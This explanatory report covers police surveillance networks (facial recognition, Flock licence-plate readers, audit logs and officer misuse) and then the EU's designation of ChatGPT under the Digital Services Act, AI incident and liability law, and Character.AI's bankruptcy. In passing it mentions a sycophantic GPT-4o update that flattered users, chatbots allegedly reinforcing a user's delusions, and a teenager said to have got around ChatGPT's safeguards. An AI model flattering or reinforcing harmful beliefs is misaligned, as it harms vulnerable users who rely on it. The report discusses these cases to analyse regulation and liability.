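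The Met is expanding its use of facial recognition. It planned permanent cameras on Oxford Street for December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). In November it announced a trial in which 100 officers can photograph suspects without consent and compare them with a million custody images, Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026) reports. Comparing a face with more images makes a false match more likely. If each comparison with a stranger has a one-in-ten-million chance of a false match, a face compared with 10,000 images has a one-in-1,000 chance of being wrongly matched. With a million images, the chance is nearly one in ten. The Met could offset this by requiring a closer resemblance, but it would then miss more of the people it is looking for.

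### Searching many towns at once

The Met's live facial recognition system deletes the face data of people who don't match its watchlist. Flock's network stores a record of every car its cameras capture, so police can later look up someone who wasn't on any list when they drove past.

To find a car, an officer enters its plate or a description such as "white pickup", a time period, and a reason for the search. The officer can search the department's own cameras, those of agencies that share with it, or cameras across a state or the whole country. The search returns a series of photographs with times and places.

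A single camera outside a supermarket shows only that a car was there. But if a driver passes eight cameras a day in several towns, the network holds 240 sightings after 30 days. The last sighting each evening and the first each morning narrow down where the driver lives. A detour every Tuesday might lead past a clinic, and a second car that keeps appearing nearby might belong to a lover. This combined record reveals more than any one town's cameras could, and none of the town councils voted to collect it.

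Connecting the cameras also increases the number of people who can search their records. If each of the roughly 7,000 agencies on the network has 20 users, 140,000 people can run searches. If one in 1,000 of them would abuse that access, that makes 140 potential abusers. A town could still be sharing its records with all 140 even if it vetted its own users perfectly.

Local rules have often failed to control the sharing of license plate data. San Francisco's police chief announced in June 2026 that federal and out-of-state agencies had "improperly" searched the city's data, Mission Local (2026) reports. An audit found that about 300 searches on these agencies' behalf broke state law, according to KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*. A City of Berkeley (2026) document lists similar failures elsewhere. Berkeley's own audit found that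 outside agencies had searched its records with the terms "ICE" and "CBP", the initials of two federal immigration agencies. In Illinois, a state audit found that Flock had broken the law by giving CBP access to Illinois data. Mountain View's police chief lost confidence in Flock and shut down all 30 of the city's cameras.

In May 2025, an officer in Johnson County, Texas, searched more than 83,000 Flock cameras nationwide for a woman suspected of having ended a pregnancy with medication. Many of the cameras were in states where abortion is legal. According to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026), her abusive partner had prompted the search. The sheriff told reporters that her family feared for her safety. Whatever the motive, officials in the other states had no chance to decide whether to allow the search of their cameras. A limit on the number of searches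 would not have stopped the officer, because he or she needed only one.

### Officers who misuse the records

The Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing two cities over plate readers, keeps the fullest public list of abuses. It had more than 100 entries when it began in August 2026, and 279 by the autumn. The institute compiles it from news reports and public records and includes only fixed cameras that are always on. It sorts the entries into four categories:

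- **Stalking:** tracking a partner, a former partner, a romantic rival or a relative.
- **Error:** a camera misreads a plate, or an officer misinterprets the data.
- **Non-law-enforcement use:** other personal searches, or misuse that the sources don't specify.
- **Other misuse:** breaches of policy, unauthorised sharing and everything else.

Some of the cases are extreme. A sheriff's deputy in Indiana faces more than 400 felony charges over about 6,000 searches for his wife, a former girlfriend and other people he knew. An officer in Lufkin, Texas, allegedly made more than 10,000 searches for a former girlfriend and people she knew.

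The list cannot show how common misuse is, because it doesn't give the total number of officers or searches from which its cases are drawn. Many entries are also allegations that no court has tested. The entries vary in size, with eight suspended officers in DeKalb County, Georgia, counted as eight entries and Roseville's 1,011 misreads counted as one. The surge in entries in the summer of 2026 may mean that more officers were misusing the cameras, or only that more people were checking for misuse.

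More than a quarter of the entries come from Georgia. In July, police in Albany, Georgia, fired and arrested five of their own officers. In August, three former deputies in Bibb County were facing charges of stalking people they were in relationships with. Georgia's high share may reflect how it handles these cases rather than worse conduct by its officers. Prosecutors there have charged several officers specifically with misusing a licence plate reader system, and departments have referred cases to a state bureau for independent investigation. In other states, similar conduct has sometimes led only to a suspension or a resignation.

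In March 2026, an audit in Pasadena, California, found that officers had searched license plate reader data only for legitimate purposes, according to Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026). The strength of this finding depends on how the auditors determined the purpose of each search.

### How an audit log works

An audit log records who searched, when, for what and why. It prevents nothing by itself, but it can lead to an officer being caught if each of these steps works:

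1. **The officer gives a reason.** In Norfolk, Virginia, police made 230,000 searches in two years, and nearly a third gave "cj", "stolen" or "inv" as the reason. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. A menu of approved reasons would stop the nonsense but not the lies.
2. **The officer gives a case number.** A reviewer can then open the case file and see whether the car has anything to do with it. If nobody looks, a number from an unrelated case will do.
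3. **A reviewer takes a sample.** A 1% sample of Norfolk's searches would be 2,300. At ten minutes each, they would take one person almost ten weeks. An officer who made 400 improper searches would have a 98% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but one who made ten would have only a 10% chance.
4. **Software flags unusual patterns.** It can check every search and notice that somebody has looked up one plate 50 times in a month. It will also flag detectives who have good reason to do that, and it can miss an officer who looks up a date once.
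5. **Somebody acts.** A supervisor has to suspend the user's access, investigate and, if necessary, call in outside investigators.

Review by a supervisor fails if the supervisor is the one misusing the cameras. Police chiefs in Georgia, Kansas and Illinois have left their jobs over allegations that they used the cameras to track former partners. In the Illinois case, the deputy chief resigned too. Searches can also be logged under the wrong person's name. An officer in Indianapolis allegedly used a colleague's account to track his former wife more than 1,000 times.

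In Los Angeles, department policy requires periodic audits of how staff use license plate data, but the audit division has issued only one report, in 2022. Technical staff check search terms every month but don't formally document the checks, which are meant to test compliance with policy, not to find misconduct.

Outsiders have often noticed misuse that departments missed. In Florida, reporters spotted unusual patterns in audit data, and police arrested a deputy who had allegedly searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date. In Massachusetts, a woman who said she had changed her identity to escape an abusive officer used HaveIBeenFlocked, a website for looking up plates in published search logs, and discovered that he had allegedly been tracking her. Publishing logs lets thousands of people check the searches that matter to them. But it can also warn suspects that the police are looking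 for them, so departments may need to delay publication or hide plates in active cases.

### Flock's changes of August 2026

In August 2026, Flock said it would recommend keeping records for seven days instead of 30. It also required police to adopt several previously optional controls by 1 January 2027. Every search will need a code from the department's case records. Officers can override this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. The audit tool will check for abnormal searches and lock out the user until the department has reviewed them. Agencies can also limit outsiders' searches of their cameras to certain offences, so a city could allow searches about murder and block those about immigration.

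The seven-day limit on data storage could make the most difference. Flock says about 90% of searches happen within a week after the data is collected. Cutting storage from 30 days to seven would remove 77% of the stored records while affecting about 10% of searches. But the limit is only a recommendation, and existing customers can keep their current settings.

The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, calls the shorter limit a possible step forward but prefers 48 hours. It worries about an exception called Evidence Mode, which preserves data when a search has a case number. If a search for white pickups near a burglary returns 500 vehicles, preserving them all would keep records on at least 499 drivers who had nothing to do with the crime. Preserving only the sightings a detective picks out as evidence would make the exception much narrower.

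The ACLU is more dismissive of the other changes. In 2025, Flock introduced a filter to block forbidden searches, such as those about abortion in states that protect it, and officers got round it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". The new offence filter also depends on the officer telling the truth. Compulsory case codes are a bigger improvement than the ACLU suggests, because a code, unlike a reason such as "investigation", can be checked against a case file. But they will achieve little unless software or a reviewer compares the plate with the case.

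The audit tool has had some success. In Savannah, Georgia, it led investigators to four officers and two civilian employees, and the department fired all six. Two of the officers had allegedly made about 400 searches each. As the ACLU points out, these successes don't show how many offenders the tool misses, and it could be catching 95% of them or 5%. An independent evaluator could estimate this from cases that came to light in other ways. If reporters and victims identified 20 offending officers whose departments were already using the tool, and it had flagged eight of them, its estimated detection rate would be around 40%. The true rate could be lower, since reporters, like the tool, tend to find the officers who search the most.

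Automatic suspension prevents a supervisor from ignoring a flag at first, but the department still decides whether to restore access. A chief who is misusing the system could clear the flag unless it also went to someone outside the department.

### Stronger limits

If police needed a warrant, a judge would have to approve each search before it happened. Robert Frommer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, called Flock's changes "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for, Rankin and Lauer report. A judge might have asked the Texas officer what crime he was investigating. But Norfolk's police made about 315 searches a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take six or seven judges working full time, including weekends. A warrant requirement would therefore force police to search far less, which is partly what its supporters want. A narrower rule could require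 a warrant to reconstruct someone's movements over several days, but not to check whether a car that just left a robbery has passed a nearby camera.

Deleting records soon after they are collected protects people even from officers who lie. The table shows how many records Flock's network would hold, at 20 billion scans a month, if every agency kept them for the same length of time.

| Rule | Time limit | Records held |
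|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire law, for plates that match no list | 3 minutes | 1.4 million |
| ACLU's proposal | 48 hours | 1.3 billion |
| Flock's new recommendation | 7 days | 4.7 billion |
| Flock's old recommendation | 30 days | 20 billion |
| Roseville's policy | 60 days | 40 billion |
| Los Angeles police, for Flock data | 5 years | 1.2 trillion |

Under the three-minute rule, police could still catch a stolen car as it passes, because alerts need no stored history. But they could not look back after a murder for cars that had been nearby. Even seven days may be too short if someone reports a crime late. A time limit also works only if the cameras delete data on schedule. In Bangor, Maine, cameras from another manufacturer, Leonardo, kept data longer than the 21 days state law allows, and the company's technicians could not fix them.

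Bans on sharing data can also fail. California and Illinois already had such laws when outside agencies searched their data. Pflugerville, Texas, covered its cameras after a resident's records request revealed that hundreds of agencies had unauthorised access. A ban is more reliable if the system blocks outside searches by default and a named official must approve each exception. Washington State's 2026 law on plate readers includes a limit on how long agencies can keep the data and a ban on using it for immigration enforcement.

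More than 50 agencies and communities cancelled, suspended or rejected contracts with Flock or switched off its cameras between January and mid-August 2026. After the inspector general's review, the Los Angeles police became the largest department to let its contract lapse. Ventura has voted to end its contract, Pasadena has decided not to renew despite its clean audit, and Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December. In early December, Flock said it would cut 28% of its staff, according to DeFlock The USA's *Surveillance Daily* (2026).

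Cancelling a camera contract ends local collection only if nobody else is collecting. Flock supplied just 138 of the roughly 1,950 plate readers available to the Los Angeles police, and the 161 mistaken matches came from Axon's cameras. A resident of a town without cameras is still recorded when driving through neighbouring towns that have them. Local officials don't always know who is collecting. Officials in Millcreek, Utah, found a Flock camera on city property and removed it because they could not determine who had installed it or who could see its data.

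### Solved crimes and changed behaviour

Plate readers clearly help with some crimes. The 337 stolen cars recovered in Los Angeles are one example, and police used Flock in the search for a suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. It is harder to say how many cases would have stayed unsolved without the cameras. Police also recover stolen cars without them, when owners spot the cars or thieves abandon them. Flock claims to have aided about a million investigations in a year, but doesn't separate cases that depended on a camera from those in which an officer only ran a search.

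Few experiments have tested how police cameras affect crime. In one from 2011, Cynthia Lum and colleagues randomly assigned crime hot spots in two areas of Virginia to patrols with plate readers, and found no measurable deterrent effect. The experiment tested only a few readers on patrol cars, so it is weak evidence about a network of 120,000 cameras that police mostly use to solve crimes rather than deter them. The Metropolitan Police report that crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the facial recognition pilot compared with the same months a year earlier. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, it is unclear whether the cameras caused the fall.

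The wave of cancellations offers a better test. Researchers could measure the share of car thefts and shootings that police solve before and after a city switches off its cameras, and compare the change with that in similar cities that keep theirs. The cities that cancel are not randomly selected, and their police may still benefit from neighbours' cameras, so the comparison would probably underestimate the network's contribution.

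There is even less evidence about whether the cameras change how people behave. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American online surveillance. Avoiding a web page is much easier than avoiding a road, though, and no comparable study of plate readers appears to exist. Researchers could look for one effect by counting visits to clinics, mosques or protests before and after cameras go up nearby.

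People have some reason to be cautious. Police across the country logged hundreds of searches of Flock's camera network connected with political protests between December 2024 and October 2025, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked a prominent critic and entered "activist recording" as the reason. In Wisconsin, deputies allegedly searched for one man's car more than 100 times after he complained about a colleague. An audit log doesn't show how many people learn of such cases and decide not to file a complaint.

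## Legal duties and liability that come with a large user base

The European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services, sets stricter rules for the largest platforms and search engines. All platforms and search engines must follow its basic rules, and those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also study and reduce the harm they might do to society. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot subject to the stricter rules.

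### The threshold of 45 million users

The law's threshold of 45 million users is equal to a tenth of the EU's population. According to the final text, published by the Council of the EU, the threshold is justified because very large services can create different risks for society from smaller ones. This argument is most convincing for harms that depend on the total number of errors. For example, a chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election can change the result only if many voters use it.

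Under the law, the European Commission, the EU's executive, designates services for stricter duties if they average at least 45 million monthly users over six months. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company and end if the service stays below 45 million for a full year.

ChatGPT's designation took a long time. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, more than two and a half times the threshold. The Commission began an assessment (Euronews, 2025). *EU weighing tighter regulation for OpenAI under Digital Services Act* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Commission was still deciding in April 2026, when a spokesman said language models needed "case-by-case" analysis. Later that month, OpenAI raised its figure to about 159 million, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification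 under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026).

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for compliance. If the Commission had designated ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI disclosed the first user figure, the duties would have started in February 2026.

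### What OpenAI has to do

OpenAI must assess four groups of risks:

- illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom of expression
- harm to elections, public debate and public security
- harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, as well as gender-based violence

The assessment must consider how severe and how likely each harm is. The law also suggests considering how many people a harm could affect and whether it is reversible. A rise in loneliness too small for any one user to notice could therefore matter if it affected enough people.

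OpenAI must repeat the assessment every year and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. The second requirement may matter more, because a chatbot can change a lot in a year. But OpenAI might not have recognised the sycophantic GPT-4o update as critical, because none of its release tests measured sycophancy. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that AI companies have little guidance on how to carry out these assessments while their models keep changing.

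OpenAI must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against each risk it identifies. The law gives examples, such as changing a service's design or testing its algorithms, but mostly leaves the choice to the company.

Researchers can also apply for data to study these risks and whether OpenAI's measures are adequate. Once regulators have vetted a researcher, a company cannot refuse data that the project needs solely to protect its commercial interests. Vermeulen and Lemoine report in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

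A separate right lets researchers access data that is already public on a service without being vetted. It will probably be less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most conversations are private. Vetted researchers could request the results of A/B tests that OpenAI has already run, which would be more valuable because they would provide randomised comparisons that outsiders can't create themselves.

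OpenAI must also publish an archive of the advertisements it shows. It began showing them in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, according to Slaughter and May.

The Commission enforces these duties with Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, because OpenAI's European company is in Ireland. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion.

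### Whether a chatbot is a search engine

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Lawmakers wrote this definition with services like Google in mind. ChatGPT can also search the web, but it often answers without searching, and it writes one answer where Google traditionally gave a list of links.

Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that the Commission should judge a service by its function, so a chatbot that combines information from many sites would count as a search engine. Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026) notes that another EU law, the AI Act, describes a chatbot searching the web as an example of how AI can provide a search engine. It adds that website owners can opt out of ChatGPT's search results with the same kind of tags they use for Google.

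The argument that ChatGPT is a search engine is weaker when ChatGPT doesn't search. In that case, the argument relies on comparing the knowledge a model stores during training to a search engine's index, since both let a system answer questions about nearly anything. But an index records which page each piece of information came from, while a model usually can't trace its knowledge to a source. Answering questions from stored knowledge is also too broad a test for a search engine, because a talking encyclopedia would meet it.

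Lorente and Gardhouse also see ChatGPT as partly a platform, meaning a service that stores what users provide and shows it to the public. Users can build and publish their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, which any registered user can find. Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI models fall outside this category because the model, not the user, writes the text. That objection is reasonable for ordinary replies but weak for custom GPTs, because people write and upload the instructions themselves.

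The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine say the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, so it is unclear how much of the chatbot the duties cover. They compare ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages.

A 15-year-old could spend months telling ChatGPT about wanting to die without the system ever searching the web. If the DSA applies only to ChatGPT's search function, OpenAI could leave such conversations out of its risk assessment, even though the law specifically covers children and mental well-being. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that the chat function could count as one of the service's "related systems", which the law requires companies to assess.

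The broader interpretation makes more sense in practice. ChatGPT starts searches automatically, so one conversation can move in and out of the search function without the user choosing it. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries. An assessment limited to those would ignore more than half of what people ask, including many of the conversations most likely to affect their well-being. But the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI could argue in court that its duties cover only search.

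### How to count a user

The DSA counts "active recipients", who don't need an account. The DSA Observatory's *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* explains that seeing a page on a platform is enough, even if the person leaves immediately. On a search engine, the person must enter a query and see results. People who own the websites in those results don't count, although a change in ranking could ruin their business. The threshold is therefore based on how many people use a service and leaves out others it affects.

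OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a newer figure of about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU for the six months to 30 September 2026. This figure covers only search, but it could still include most regular ChatGPT users in the EU. If ChatGPT searches for 46% of queries and each query is independent, someone who sends ten queries a month has a 99.8% chance of triggering at least one search.

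Under EU rules, a company should count a person who uses both its app and its website once "where possible", and it may leave out bots if it can identify them without extra tracking. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) notes that the rules neither require nor allow companies to track people just to avoid counting them twice. A more accurate count would mean more surveillance of users, and the EU accepted some double counting.

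Companies have conflicting incentives when they count their users. A low count can keep a service below the threshold and can reduce the annual fee that designated companies pay towards their own supervision, but a high count impresses advertisers and investors. The Commission can use other information if it doubts a company's figure, and can designate a service whose owner refuses to provide a figure.

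In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court let the Commission count all 83 million monthly users of the online fashion shop Zalando. The company had argued that only about 31 million should count because the others had not seen offers from outside sellers, but it could not show which users had seen them. A chatbot developer that couldn't tell who had used its search function might face the same result.

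In December 2026, social media users began to question OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, citing a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). According to the footnote, OpenAI counts logged-in users by email address and everyone else by browser cookie. Someone with two accounts counts twice, and so does someone who uses ChatGPT on both a phone and a laptop without logging in. The researchers expected the number of accounts to "somewhat exceed" the number of people.

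Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* reports that nobody has shown that OpenAI manipulated the number of users, and that it's unclear whether the company still counts them this way. If one account in ten were a duplicate, ChatGPT would have about 1.08 billion weekly users, and estimates that multiply a rate by 1.2 billion people would be about a ninth too high.

Duplicates can't account for ChatGPT's designation, because its 185.6 million users would fall below the 45 million threshold only if OpenAI had counted each person more than four times on average. Duplicates matter far more for Roblox, which the Commission designated on the same day with 46.6 million users. If only 3.5% of those were duplicates, Roblox would fall below the threshold.

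### Laws that depend on something other than size

The EU's AI Act regulates AI mainly according to how risky its use is. For example, it classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk, even if only a few companies use it. The software's developer must collect evidence of how it performs after release and report serious incidents. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

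California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act sets a similar revenue threshold and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

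Other laws cover a type of product. California's SB 243 applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue. New York has a similar law.

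Each approach leaves out systems that can affect many people:

| Trigger | Example | A system it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | DSA | Software that a few thousand recruiters use to screen millions of applicants |
| Risk of the use | AI Act's high-risk rules | A general chatbot that flatters its users |
| Computing power and revenue | SB 53, RAISE Act | Character.AI, a popular companion app from a much smaller company |
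| Type of product | SB 243 | A work assistant that people consult instead of their colleagues |

A single service can fall into more than one of these gaps. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, so it could not have reached the DSA's threshold either, even though teenagers were spending hours a day on it. The companion laws, which were most clearly designed for it, took effect only after families had started suing the company. The work assistant in the last row might be harmless, but the trial in which people gave up AI for two weeks suggests that ordinary practical use can reduce contact with others.

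Combining the triggers would close more gaps than lowering any one of them. If the EU cut its threshold to five million users, the recruitment software would still not be covered, because job applicants don't count as its users. A threshold based on people affected would cover it, but someone would have to estimate how many people each system affects. That is easy for a program that scores applicants, but may be impossible for a chatbot that affects people through someone else's decisions.

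### Which incidents companies must report

Laws on reporting AI incidents also differ in what they consider an incident.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread cases |
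| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury or death | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general models to report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that a model is in this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The reporting duty has applied since August 2025, so postponing the high-risk rules did not remove it.

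None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to report the GPT-4o update, because nobody had linked it to a death or serious injury when the company withdrew it. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have met SB 53's definition either. That law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The shooting had fewer victims than that, and the model had not escaped its developer's control.

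Companies also can't report harm they don't know about. If a user dies, OpenAI may first learn of it from a lawyer's letter. NIST's workshop participants also warned that incident reports are poor at revealing harm spread thinly over many people. For chatbots, a yearly count of conversations about suicide, and the share that got a poor response, would be more useful than any list of incidents. SB 243 partly meets this need by requiring operators, from July 2027, to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

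### What an outside auditor can see

An audit could reveal problems that a company has not reported. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets rules for the yearly audits under the DSA. The auditor can demand documents, data, interviews with staff, and access to algorithms and testing environments. For ChatGPT, this should allow an auditor to run its own prompts through the system and check OpenAI's figures on bad replies against the underlying records, which is more access than any outside researcher has had.

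However, the auditor bases its criteria on benchmarks that the company provides and uses to judge its own compliance. Suppose OpenAI's benchmark were that 90% of replies in difficult conversations about suicide should meet its standards. If the auditor measured 91% but thought the benchmark should be 99%, the correct conclusion under the rules would be "positive with comments". The company would pass, and the auditor's most important criticism, that the benchmark is too low, would appear only as a comment.

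The company also chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It must check that the auditor is independent, and it may not influence the methods or conclusions or make the fee depend on the result. But an auditor that wants to be hired again next year still has a reason to be lenient.

Changing how auditors are hired, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Some plants were randomly assigned to a new system in which auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, could not choose their clients and faced random checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met pollution limits, and the plants polluted less. Because several things changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement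 came from changing who paid the auditors. Pollution is also easier to measure than a risk to public debate. Still, the EU could adopt the same system by charging companies for audits and assigning the auditors itself.

Auditors have published yearly reports on the first designated platforms since late 2024. In the first round, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which left readers without an independent opinion on the most disputed questions. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative than the overall verdict, which is positive only if all the evidence shows that the company complies. A gap in an advertising archive and a failure to protect children could both make the overall verdict negative.

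After a negative finding, the company has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't and what it will do instead. To fine the company, the Commission has to build its own case. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later, partly over its advertising archive and its refusal to give researchers access to public data. Both issues are fairly easy to check, but a case about whether a chatbot has done enough to limit emotional dependence could take much longer.

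Audits of the first platforms became public about 15 months after their duties began. On the same timetable, the first audit of ChatGPT would appear around April 2028, two and a half years after OpenAI disclosed that it had passed the threshold. By then, OpenAI will probably have replaced the audited models several times.

American companies have promised outside audits sooner, but under looser rules. On 29 September 2026, several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

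Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire the auditors, so they will sign contracts before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. Signing early might do no harm if the contracts can change later, but a company could also agree to a narrow audit and cite it as proof that it kept its promise. The accord would be much more useful if it required companies to publish the contracts and the findings. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that ignores a bad finding risks its reputation and its relationship with the government, but not a fine set by law.

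### Proving that a chatbot caused harm

Regulation is meant to prevent harm, but people who have already suffered it usually have to sue. They generally have to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot raises the annual suicide rate among its heaviest users from 100 per million to 120. It then causes 20 of every 120 suicides in this group, so the chance that it caused any particular death is about 17%, far below the 50% that a civil court normally requires. On these statistics alone, every family that sued would lose, including the families of the 20 people whose deaths the chatbot caused. They could win on such evidence only if the chatbot had at least doubled the risk.

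In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at such an early stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the app was a defective product. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle this case and several other families' cases. Settlements can compensate families quickly, but they leave the question of cause undecided, so families who sue later still have to prove it.

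In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. They allege that the company's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he was at risk before he used it, and that he got around its safeguards.

Both sides' figures come from the same conversations. The flags are good evidence that OpenAI could have known about the danger, but they don't establish what would have happened if it had acted. A transcript can also overstate the chatbot's role, by making it look like the cause of a decision the person had already made, or understate it, by omitting the friends the person stopped calling.

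Other cases concern victims who never used the chatbot. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman in Connecticut, sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. Causation is harder to prove here because her son's decision came between the chatbot's words and her death. But Adams had accepted no terms of service and could not have protected herself by using the product differently.

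The EU's revised Product Liability Directive may make such cases easier to win. It treats software, including AI, as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that a defect caused the harm once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company then has to disprove it. A court can also order the company to disclose evidence.

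Even generous rules of proof won't make lawsuits work for very small harms. Nobody will sue because a chatbot made them a tenth of a standard deviation lonelier, and no court could determine which users would have been lonely anyway. A regulator can act on a trial showing that a feature harms users on average, without identifying individual victims, so the DSA's risk assessments suit this kind of harm better than lawsuits do.

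### What Character.AI's bankruptcy shows

Plaintiffs who win damages can collect them only if the defendant can pay. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

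An American bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders whose loans are secured by its assets get paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy, while people with injury claims usually share what is left with other ordinary creditors. Suppose $12 million of the $32 million went to lenders and costs, and the remaining creditors had valid claims of $100 million. Each would get 20 cents for every dollar owed. If a jury then awarded one family $10 million, the family would receive about $2 million.

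The service can survive the company's bankruptcy. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the platform will keep running and user data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Such a sale usually lets the buyer take over a business without most of its old debts and legal claims. The new owner could therefore keep earning money from a product while the people that product has already harmed share a fixed sum.

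If the buyer had to take on every old claim, it would bid less or not at all, and the creditors could end up with even less. But letting the buyer avoid those claims weakens the threat of liability that is supposed to make companies careful. A start-up worth $32 million has little more to fear from causing $1 billion in harm than from causing $50 million, because either would wipe it out.

The bankruptcy also affected people with no claim against the company. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). Some users had told the company's characters things they had told nobody else. Including those conversations in the sale would raise more money for creditors. A law could require a failed company to delete intimate conversations unless each user agrees to the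 transfer, though creditors would then recover less.

A richer partner can pay some of the damages that a small developer can't. Google was a defendant in the families' lawsuits and could afford to pay, but not every small developer has a partner like that. Another option is compulsory insurance. California already requires insurance or an equivalent guarantee from companies that test driverless cars. An insurer would have its own reasons to inspect a chatbot before covering it and could charge more for one that fails its tests.

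Insurance works best when claims are independent, but one bad update can affect all of a chatbot's users. An insurer might receive no claims for five years and then thousands at once. It would have to charge a high premium, cap what it pays or refuse to cover the developer.
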